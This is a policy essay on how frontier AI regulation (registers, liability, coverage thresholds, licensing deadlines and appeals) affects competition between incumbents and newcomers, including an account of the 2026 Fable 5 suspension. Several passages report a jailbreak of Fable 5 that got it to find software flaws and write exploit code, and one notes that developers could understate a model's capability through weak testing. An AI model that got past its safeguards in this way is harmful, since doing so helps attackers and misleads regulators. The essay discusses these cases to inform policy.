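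The comparison with European phone companies is weaker on safety. A bad phone company drops calls, and a regulator can punish it the next month, so Europe could wait until something went wrong before acting.

### What a public register should not reveal

A register can also damage competition without keeping anyone out, if it shows rivals too much about one another. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to collect and publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping that buyers would shop around. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case*, found that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while Danish inflation was about 1 or 2 percent. They found little evidence that a building boom or a shortage of capacity explained the rise.

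The explanation is close to Stigler's account of secret discounts. Once the authority published the real prices, rivals could see and match any discount, so a firm had less reason to offer one. This is one study of one product. Concrete is unusually suited to the effect because it hardens too quickly to travel far, so each area has only a few sellers, though frontier AI also has only a few.

AI companies already publish most of their prices, but they hide from one another how large their next training run is, when it starts and when the model will come out. If a public register listed these plans, a company thinking of spending less on its next model could check whether its rivals were doing the same, and would be much less afraid of being overtaken.

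A pacing agreement requires this same information, because developers won't slow down unless they can see that the others have too. The solution is for developers to send their plans to the government in confidence, so that officials can check whether each one is keeping its commitment without showing rivals the details.

The FRONTIER Act gets this mostly right. Its register contains no plans. Developers publish the facts about a model when they release it, and confidentially send the Under Secretary regular assessments of risks from internal use. The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress on safety incidents must be anonymized and aggregated. Hadfield and colleagues, and later McKernon and colleagues, also wanted confidential filings, but mainly to protect trade secrets.

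Publishing only totals does little to hide each firm's plans when there are so few firms. If a register published the total computing power that two companies planned to use, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. From 1996 until they withdrew the guidance in 2023, American antitrust agencies treated some exchanges of price and cost data among health-care providers as safe from antitrust challenge. The data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, with none supplying over a quarter of any figure. Data from frontier AI developers would probably fail the last test, so a register should publish planned spending or computing power only after the models are released, if at all.

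### Liability and insurance

Liability has the lowest entry cost of the three, since a developer needs nobody's permission and pays only if it causes harm. It also makes use of what developers know and regulators don't, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of.

Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Steven Shavell (1986) called this *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a newcomer with $2 billion in assets causes $50 billion of damage. It goes bankrupt and its victims recover 4 cents on the dollar, so it had little reason to spend money preventing the other $48 billion. A much richer company would pay far more of what it owed. Unlike fixed compliance costs, which favor incumbents, this problem favors newcomers, especially reckless ones.

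Compulsory insurance would make newcomers bear more of the cost, but it would bring back a barrier to entry. Suppose the law required $1 billion of cover and insurers charged 2 percent for it, or $20 million a year. That would be 4 percent of revenue for a company at New York's $500 million threshold, and about 0.03 percent for Anthropic at its August revenue rate. Insurers would probably charge a company without a track record more. They could also refuse to cover it, which would in effect let a private insurer deny it a license, without published criteria or a right of appeal. Insurers may not be ready to offer this cover either, since in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary policies.

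American nuclear power has a cheaper arrangement for entrants. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident anywhere in the industry costs more than that, every owner must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor to a shared fund of about $16 billion. Owners pay nothing into the fund before such an accident. A similar scheme for AI would cost a newcomer little at the start, but it would make every developer liable for its rivals' accidents and so give incumbents a defensible reason to want risky newcomers kept out.

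An article in Common Dreams raises a more basic objection, that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which isn't true of a catastrophe that kills a large share of the population. It concludes that only rules that apply before release can work.

Gabriel Weil (2024) offers a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would let courts add punitive damages when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the same carelessness causes a small accident about once every ten years, the court would have to add $1 billion to the damages each time to make the company bear the full expected cost. The company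 would then have a reason to be careful long before a catastrophe.

The extra award under this proposal might be unconstitutional. If the small accident did $5 million of damage, the award would be 200 times larger, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the actual damage or more would be constitutional. Congress might get around this with a fixed penalty or a tax. A judge would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which is the estimate that makes licensing hard, but would at least have a real accident to examine. If no smaller accident comes before a catastrophe, nobody can sue in time, and liability adds nothing to the company's own fear of ruin.

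## Deciding which developers are covered

Whatever instrument a legislature chooses, it has to say which developers must comply. A rule that applies to every developer may stop a startup from getting close to the leading companies, whereas a rule that applies only to those companies costs the startup nothing until it has nearly caught up. Current laws and proposals use four tests: the amount of computation used to develop a model, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI, and what the model can do.

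### What each test catches

A compute test covers anyone who pays for a large enough training run. An Nvidia H100, a chip many developers have trained on, performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many startups can afford.

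*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, notes that the data centers that supply a developer's compute may be able to confirm how much it used. But the report advises against using compute alone to decide which developers are covered, partly because compute doesn't reflect how people will use the model.

Developers can also get around a compute test without lying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer can make a finished model more capable without further training by giving it more time to work on each answer. A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version of the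 RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take 10^25 in a little over two years.

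Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A revenue test would exempt such a company however much it spent on training. A company may also be able to lower its reported revenue by selling its model through a cloud provider's store and counting only its own share of each sale. Inflation also lowers a fixed dollar threshold in real terms, so the test gradually covers smaller companies.

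A spending test would cover Safe Superintelligence, but the drafters have to decide which spending counts. The FRONTIER Act counts money for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", however the company treats it in its accounts. Including security and evaluation means that a company that spends more on protecting and testing its models reaches the next tier sooner. Drafters could avoid this by leaving those two out.

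A capability test comes closest to measuring danger. It would cover a five-person company with a dangerous model and exempt a large company with a harmless one. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies, so even companies that turn out to be exempt pay for testing. The results also depend on how hard the tester tries. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that capping the computation an agent may use in a test changes its measured capability, and that modest caps seem to understate what models can do in cyberattacks. A developer that wanted to score below the threshold could test its model with little computation.

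*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that capability tests can't find dangers nobody has thought of. It proposes keeping a compute threshold that regulators can revise quickly, using the tests to decide where to set it.

As training gets cheaper, a fixed capability threshold stays just as relevant to safety, but more developers cross it. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A threshold that covered only the leaders when a law passed could cover their followers soon afterwards. A legislature that wants to bind only the leaders would need a moving threshold, such as a set distance behind the best model, and would have to accept that the law would stop covering older models that are still dangerous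 as the leaders advanced.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act uses three of the four tests. Compute determines whether the bill applies to a developer, and revenue and spending determine how much of it applies.

The first tier covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by stopping just short of it and doing the rest afterwards. Companies in this tier must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

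A company in the first tier becomes a "large" developer if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. It must then register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed assessor.

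Suppose that, some time after the law takes effect, a new company spends $150 million in its first year and trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. It has no duties under the bill. In its second year it spends $400 million and starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which puts it in the first tier that day. In its third year it spends $50 million a month. Its total spending reaches $1 billion at the end of September, so if it has earned more than $50 million, it becomes a large developer on October 1. It then has 90 days to write a framework, hire an auditor and register. Companies that already qualify when the bill becomes law get a full year, so a drafter could reasonably give a newcomer the same.

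The revenue and spending totals include affiliates, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing itself into smaller subsidiaries. But the bill doesn't define control, so a startup can't be sure whether a cloud company that owns 30 percent of it and holds board seats is an affiliate. If it is, the startup may count as a very large developer because of its investor's revenue. The definition of affiliate also mentions only control "through an intermediary". Corporate law normally includes direct control too, and without it a company that directly owns its AI subsidiary could argue that the two aren't affiliates.

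The Under Secretary must review these thresholds at least every two years and may raise any of them but never lower them, so incumbents can't persuade the agency to extend the law to smaller rivals. In July, thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* described a critic who called the bill awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. That fear is misplaced for small developers, because raising the thresholds can't bring them under the law.

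The drawback is that the compute threshold probably needs to fall. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models posing catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But if officials found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, they would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. An efficient incumbent could also lobby officials to raise the compute threshold until the incumbent's own models were no longer covered. It would be better to let the agency lower the compute threshold, but only for companies above the spending threshold, which small challengers haven't reached.

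### California, New York and the EU

| Law or bill | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, first tier | Over 10^26 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Same | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Same | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, for the heavier duties |
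| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, for the main duties |
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | None |

A company with $400 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in annual AI spending would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California or New York. A company with $600 million in revenue and $200 million in AI spending would be a large developer in both states but not under the federal bill. The federal revenue threshold works out to only about $17 million a year, so in practice a company's status under the bill depends on its AI spending.

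California's working group called general tests of company size "generally undesirable" in its 2025 report, but the legislature adopted one. The state's rules may soon change. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, reports that the state passed several more AI safety laws this autumn, and that the legislature, which returns on December 7, has yet to act on Newsom's further recommendations.

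The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but its developer can try to show that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can raise or lower the threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the presumption was still in force in September 2026 and doesn't count computation done after training.

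The EU has no exemption for small companies that cross the threshold, so one successful training run costing about $14 million can put a startup under the same safety duties as Google. The Commission can lift those duties, but the startup must first persuade it that the model is harmless.

### What the same duty costs at different sizes

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the FRONTIER Act would cost a developer. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year, enough to employ about 30 people at $330,000 each. The share of a developer's budget depends on its size:

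| Yearly AI spending | Position under the FRONTIER Act | Cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | First tier at most | 20% |
| $333 million | At the spending threshold for large developers | 3% |
| $3.3 billion | At the spending threshold for very large developers | 0.3% |

A company spending $50 million a year would not pay 20 percent of that under the bill, because the tiers are designed to avoid that cost and the first tier requires only reports. If compliance costs $10 million a year, Congress would be accepting a burden of about 3 percent of spending on the smallest large developer. To keep that burden below 1 percent, the spending threshold would have to rise to $3 billion over 36 months.

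Published prices for related work vary widely. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Renda and colleagues estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Even the company spending $50 million could afford that. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is $200 million a year, which would be 6 percent of spending for a developer at the very large threshold and 60 percent for one at the large threshold. Neither price is for the bill's exact duties, but they show why continuous outside assessment should stay in the top tier.

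### A leader below the compute threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Four days earlier, David Sacks had put leading models at about 10^27 while arguing that a threshold of 10^25 was far too low (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Companies usually keep these figures secret, so even well-connected outsiders have to guess.

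Anthropic would probably still be a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, because a single model above 10^26 is enough for a company to qualify. backslashN (2026) notes in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Kaplan's figure includes the reinforcement learning after the initial training. Another user replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

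But the bill's main duties concern frontier models, and most of this year's Claude models would not qualify. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report on them, and the government could not use an emergency order to restrict them. If Anthropic had trained every model with fewer than 10^26 operations, none of the bill's tiers would include it, despite its billions in revenue.

A compute threshold meant to bind leaders and spare challengers could do the reverse if a challenger is less efficient. Suppose the leader trains its best model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a challenger with weaker algorithms needs 2 × 10^26 to build a slightly worse one. If the threshold lies between those figures, the challenger must publish a report and can receive an emergency order, but the leader has neither burden.

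Other technical measures can also rank models wrongly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set shared limits on AI development using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text early in its training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's objection that GPT-4.5 did better than OpenAI's o3 on this measure but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, 137 to 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

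Anthropic proposes a lower threshold for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and had recommended 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants the lower threshold in order to burden rivals, although Anthropic could also bear the cost more easily.

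Sacks objects that the lower threshold would eventually cover more than the leading developers. In October he wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Sacks would be right about a bill with only a compute test, but Anthropic's June framework also has revenue and spending tests, which would exempt nearly every startup as long as the dollar amounts kept up with the industry's growth.

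Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed a simpler solution in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which is to regulate companies according to their overall spending on AI research instead of the size of each training run. The law would then cover the leading company's most capable models even if the company had trained them very efficiently. A challenger would not be covered until its budget approached the leader's, however much compute it used.

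### Staying just below the threshold

Companies may change their behavior to avoid crossing a threshold. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French labor laws, many of which apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must, for example, set up a works council and follow stricter rules for large layoffs. Many French firms had just under 50 employees and far fewer had just over. The study estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. It put the cost to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages could not fall freely, but only 0.02 percent if they could, so most of the loss came from the way French wages are set.

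Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared companies' own reports with social-security records and concluded that many firms under-reported their headcount to stay below 50 employees. If companies under-report employees, whom a labor inspector can count, they may well under-report training operations, which a regulator can't easily check.

Compute is the easiest of the four tests to stay under. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could cut it by a sixth to avoid exceeding the 10^26 threshold. If algorithmic improvements halve the computation needed every eight months, they would make up for the reduction in about two months. A company already above the spending thresholds has the strongest incentive to do this, because under the FRONTIER Act a model above 10^26 could bring it all three tiers of duties at once.

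Few ambitious companies would hold their spending below $1 billion over three years to save $10 million a year, because they would fall behind their rivals. But the spending threshold could discourage mergers, including those that would help challengers compete with the leaders. Two challengers that had each spent $600 million would become a large developer if they merged. Phasing in the duties over a year or two would reduce this problem.

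### Open-weight developers and fine-tuners

The FRONTIER Act has no separate threshold for open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, and a company that later releases the weights of a closed frontier model may have to publish a new risk report. Open developers that earn little from their models may stay below the revenue thresholds, but Meta's advertising revenue would put it above them. In a July post, thezvi argued that in practice the bill left open models free of duties while imposing expensive ones on closed laboratories, and that its critics still treated it as an attempt to kill open source.

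Some duties after release are harder for open developers to meet than restrictions before release. A company that runs its own model can see when somebody uses it for an attack, but a developer that has published its weights may learn of an attack from the news. An emergency order also can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The bill applies to foreign companies doing business with the United States, but a Chinese laboratory that publishes a model online could ignore it much more easily than an American startup could. Exempting all open developers would remove the startup's disadvantage, but it would also exempt Meta and give closed companies a reason to publish dangerous models.

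The FRONTIER Act creates a more immediate problem for people who fine-tune open models, because its count of operations includes the original training run. A startup that adds 10^24 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 has arguably "trained" a frontier model. It would then owe reports on a model that somebody else built, and the original developer could spread the cost of that reporting over far more customers.

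The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer a better rule. A company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of the model's developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this startup, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, or 67 times what it used. Few fine-tuners would come close to that. But removing a model's safeguards also takes little computation, so a law should prohibit or restrict this directly, whatever the company's size.

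### The danger that small developers pose

Exempting small developers is good for competition, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a small company built it. If the computation needed to train a given model halves every eight months, one that costs $140 million to train today would cost $14 million in a little over two years, even if chips got no cheaper, and would then be below the compute threshold in all the American schemes above. backslashN raises the same concern about international agreements that monitor large computing clusters, because developers outside those clusters could build dangerous models sooner than the agreements assume.

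The best defense of the exemption is that the developers with the most compute will probably discover new dangerous abilities first, which gives governments time to prepare before smaller developers can copy them, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. If a leader's tests show that a model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals can start fixing them. But they would have only four months to do so if open developers trailed the leader by that much.

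A legislature could set different thresholds for different duties. Expensive duties, such as audits, could apply only to companies that spend above a set amount, because only large companies can afford them. Incident reports and emergency orders cost a careful developer almost nothing until something goes wrong, so they could apply to any model that shows a specified dangerous ability, whoever trained it. A startup with a safe model would then face no fixed costs, but its size would not exempt it from reporting or emergency orders if its model helped someone attack a hospital.

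## Writing license criteria, deadlines and appeals

Thresholds determine which developers need a license. Criteria and deadlines determine what a newcomer above the threshold must prove and how long the licensing body may take to decide. Even a scheme with a high threshold can keep out the next serious rival if officials may refuse its application for any reason or never decide on it.

### Need or published criteria

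Under a discretionary license, the applicant must persuade officials that licensing it would serve the public. Most American states, for example, require a "certificate of need" from anyone who wants to build certain medical facilities, and existing hospitals can usually argue that the area has enough beds already. Under licensing as of right, the law lists the criteria and the licensing body must license everyone who meets them. Driver's licenses work this way, so an examiner can't fail a good driver because the roads are crowded.

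In 1838, New York replaced discretionary bank charters with licensing as of right. Until then, each new bank needed its own act of the legislature, and politicians steered charters to their allies. Under the Free Banking Act, anyone who met published conditions could open a bank. The main condition was depositing bonds or mortgages with the state to back the bank's notes. Dozens of banks opened within two years, and some soon failed. Licensing as of right admits every applicant who meets the criteria, so criteria that are too weak can admit firms that are likely to fail.

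It is still the better choice for AI. Incumbents would readily tell an official that the country doesn't need a fifth frontier developer, and most of the safety case for licensing doesn't depend on whether that is true. The exception is the argument that each additional developer adds danger, however careful it is. A legislature that believes this should set the number of licenses itself and defend it, because an official deciding case by case will hear mostly from the firms already licensed.

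Published criteria can also be too vague to limit officials' discretion. If the law requires "adequate safeguards", officials can refuse anyone. American courts have long distrusted such permits where speech is involved. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship law that left the exhibitor to challenge a ban in court, with no assurance of a prompt decision, and held that the censor must carry the burden of proof. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but would build the same kind of protection into any scheme that licenses them. That is sensible, since a court may one day require such protections and they help newcomers anyway.

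### A gate without criteria, June and July 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were "covered". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order stated that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorized mandatory licensing.

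Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefense partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

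Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including a competitor's, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government's account is less well documented. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

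The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed in private negotiations to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts more harmless coding work.

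OpenAI went through a milder version. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that on June 26 the company released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month, and had expected to stagger the release but not to clear each customer. It objected that this should not become "the long-term default". It released the model publicly on July 9, after the government agreed.

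In August the administration finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic works as a threat behind every later "request". It adds that secret rules would let a president hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The think tank opposes Trump on most things, but it concedes that the order may have been legitimate. In October its technology policy chief, Adam Conner, published *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on the legal site Lawfare. It lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to see it.

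None of this proves that officials favored anyone. Both companies were leaders, and both released their models within three weeks. It is harder to guess what would happen to a company without their access. OpenAI's chief executive met with the White House in early June about the release. Anthropic promised the government dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for testing, neither of which a company of 60 people could offer.

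### What section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders show how a law can limit a regulator's power to block AI models. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would require a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

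The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

| | Order against Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials had to show | No public finding | Nothing, since it was a request | Imminent catastrophic risk |
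| Time limit | None announced | None announced | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| Terms for lifting it | Negotiated in private | Not public | Stated in the order |
| Who could review it | Courts, to a very limited extent | Nobody | A hearing officer, then the courts |
| How long it lasted | 19 days | 13 days | Not law |

The courts' role in the first column is small because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary review of agencies' actions.

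Anthropic would probably have won a case under section 8 if its tests were right. For cyberattacks, the bill counts only help "not otherwise publicly available", and the company says models already on the market gave the same help. But the section governs only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that preferred export controls could avoid the hearing by citing foreign access or national security in general. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review whatever authority a president uses, and the bill needs a sentence requiring both.

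The bill also appears to allow unlimited renewals. Even without a renewal, a provisional order followed by a final order would keep a model off the market for 135 days.

### What a month of waiting costs

A newcomer that spends $20 million a month on researchers and chips and has nothing on sale yet would spend $120 million during a six-month review. If it had raised $300 million, two-fifths of its money would be gone before it learned whether anyone wanted the product. It would spend $90 million during the 135 days of emergency orders.

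Review delays can also reduce a newcomer's lead. Suppose its model is three months ahead of the nearest rival's. If only the newcomer has to wait a month for review, it loses a third of that lead. If both wait a month, it keeps its whole lead over that rival. Equal delays therefore do little to change the order in which licensed firms launch, although they help anyone outside the scheme. Unequal delays can change that order. A licensing body that already knows an incumbent's staff and systems might take one month to review its application and four months to review a newcomer's. A newcomer that finished its model three months before the incumbent would then launch on the same day.

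An incumbent loses more dollars from a delay. If it earns $5 billion a month and the new model would add 5 percent, each month of delay costs it $250 million, more than twelve times what the newcomer loses. But it can still sell its older models, as Anthropic did throughout June. A startup whose only model was Fable 5 would have had no product for 19 days, without knowing when it might have one again.

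The incumbent's larger dollar loss gives the biggest companies a strong reason to lobby for fast decisions. If the same deadline binds the licensing body in every case, newcomers benefit from that lobbying too.

### Model clauses

A drafter could start from the wording below and change the numbers.

> **Criteria.** The licensing body shall license any applicant that shows, by any reliable method, that (a) its model, with the safeguards it will use, gives nobody materially more ability to cause a listed harm than products on public sale at the baseline date, and (b) an attacker with the resources listed in the Schedule could not steal the model. The licensing body shall not consider how many developers hold licenses or whether the market needs another developer.

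This clause sets a standard for results and lets developers choose how to meet it. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with filters that screen requests and a rule that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days. A law that required those two measures would shut out a developer that had instead kept dangerous material out of its training data.

Comparing a model with what people can already buy also avoids an impossible standard. Anthropic says that no developer can make a model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around its safeguards, and that if the government recalled every developer's product over one narrow jailbreak, all new releases would stop. Under part (a), the June dispute would have been a question of measurement that government testers could have settled in days.

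If the baseline moved with every release, many small increases in danger could each pass and add up to a large one. The licensing body could instead move it once a year, after public comment. Open-weight models need different treatment because users can remove the safeguards. Testers would have to remove them before testing, and part (b) would make no sense for a model that anyone may download.

Someone must also decide how to score a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google based on how much ability the technique adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes and how easily people can find it. These are sensible measures of results, but large incumbents are choosing them, so a licensing body should let other developers challenge the scale before adopting it.

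> **Reasons.** The licensing body may refuse a license only in writing. For each criterion that the applicant has not met, it shall name the criterion, give the evidence, and say what change would satisfy that criterion.

The letter that Anthropic received would not satisfy this clause. Written reasons also help later applicants if the licensing body publishes them with trade secrets removed.

> **Deadline.** The licensing body must decide within 30 days of receiving an application. It may pause this period once, for up to 10 days, to ask for missing information. If it has not decided by the deadline, the license takes effect.

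American drug law has a similar default for human trials. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders it to hold. It must wait for approval to sell the drug. Without the limit of one request, an agency could keep restarting the clock by finding the application incomplete.

Deadlines can make officials careless. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the figures. An understaffed agency is the greater worry. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the regulations and reporting systems that the bill's new office would have to produce within 180 days. If Congress also required such an office to decide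 license applications within 30 days, some models would get through unexamined. Some models still waiting for an outside assessor might also get through, unless the law required the assessment before the clock started, in which case developers would have to wait before applying instead.

> **Fee.** The applicant shall pay 0.04 percent of its spending on AI development in the previous year.

Suppose three incumbents that each spend $10 billion a year and three newcomers that each spend $240 million apply for licenses, and each review costs $2 million. A flat fee of $2 million would take 0.02 percent of an incumbent's spending and 0.8 percent of a newcomer's, about 40 times the share. Under the clause, each company pays 0.04 percent of its spending, which is $4 million for an incumbent and $96,000 for a newcomer. The fees add up to slightly more than the $12 million cost of the six reviews.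 The FDA has a cruder rule, which waives the fee of more than $4 million on a small company's first application.

> **Appeal.** The applicant may appeal to a tribunal whose members take no part in licensing and have no interest in any developer. The licensing body must prove that its decision was right. The tribunal must decide within 30 days and may grant the license itself.

The last phrase is there because courts usually send a bad decision back to the agency, which may refuse again on new grounds, and a developer can survive only a limited number of rounds. Under these clauses, a newcomer that appealed at once would have a final answer in at most 70 days. This would cost it about $47 million instead of the $120 million above, which is still a lot for a newcomer that wins its appeal.

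### The default when someone alleges a catastrophe

Automatic approval is hard to defend if officials think that a model could help to kill thousands of people and have merely run out of time. In that case the default should be no, for a short period and at some cost to the official who invokes it:

> **Exception.** The license shall not take effect by default if the head of the licensing body certifies before the deadline, with evidence, that release would create an imminent catastrophic risk. The certificate lapses after 45 days unless a court finds that the evidence supports it.

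A 45-day hold on its model costs the newcomer $30 million. If the feared catastrophe would do $1 billion of damage, the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's range, the hold is worth it when it has more than a 3 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the damage would be $100 billion, the chance need only exceed 0.03 percent. Customers also lose something, so the true break-even points are higher. Because no official can estimate a chance as small as 0.03 percent, there is reason to let a serious allegation stop the clock, but only briefly. Without the expiry date, a cautious agency could certify every application it had no time to read.

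A company that runs its own model can switch it off if an emergency order arrives the day after a default approval, but an open-weight release can't be undone. If the regulator misses its deadline on an open-weight application, the application should perhaps go to the tribunal instead of being granted automatically. Open developers would then wait some weeks longer than closed ones, so this rule should apply only to models that have crossed a danger threshold in testing.

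### Britain's staged bank license

Britain changed how it licensed banks because so few people were opening them. When Metro Bank opened in 2010, it was the first new high-street bank in more than a century. Founders complained that regulators would not grant a license until they had seen the computer systems, staff and capital, but investors would not pay for any of it until they had seen the license.

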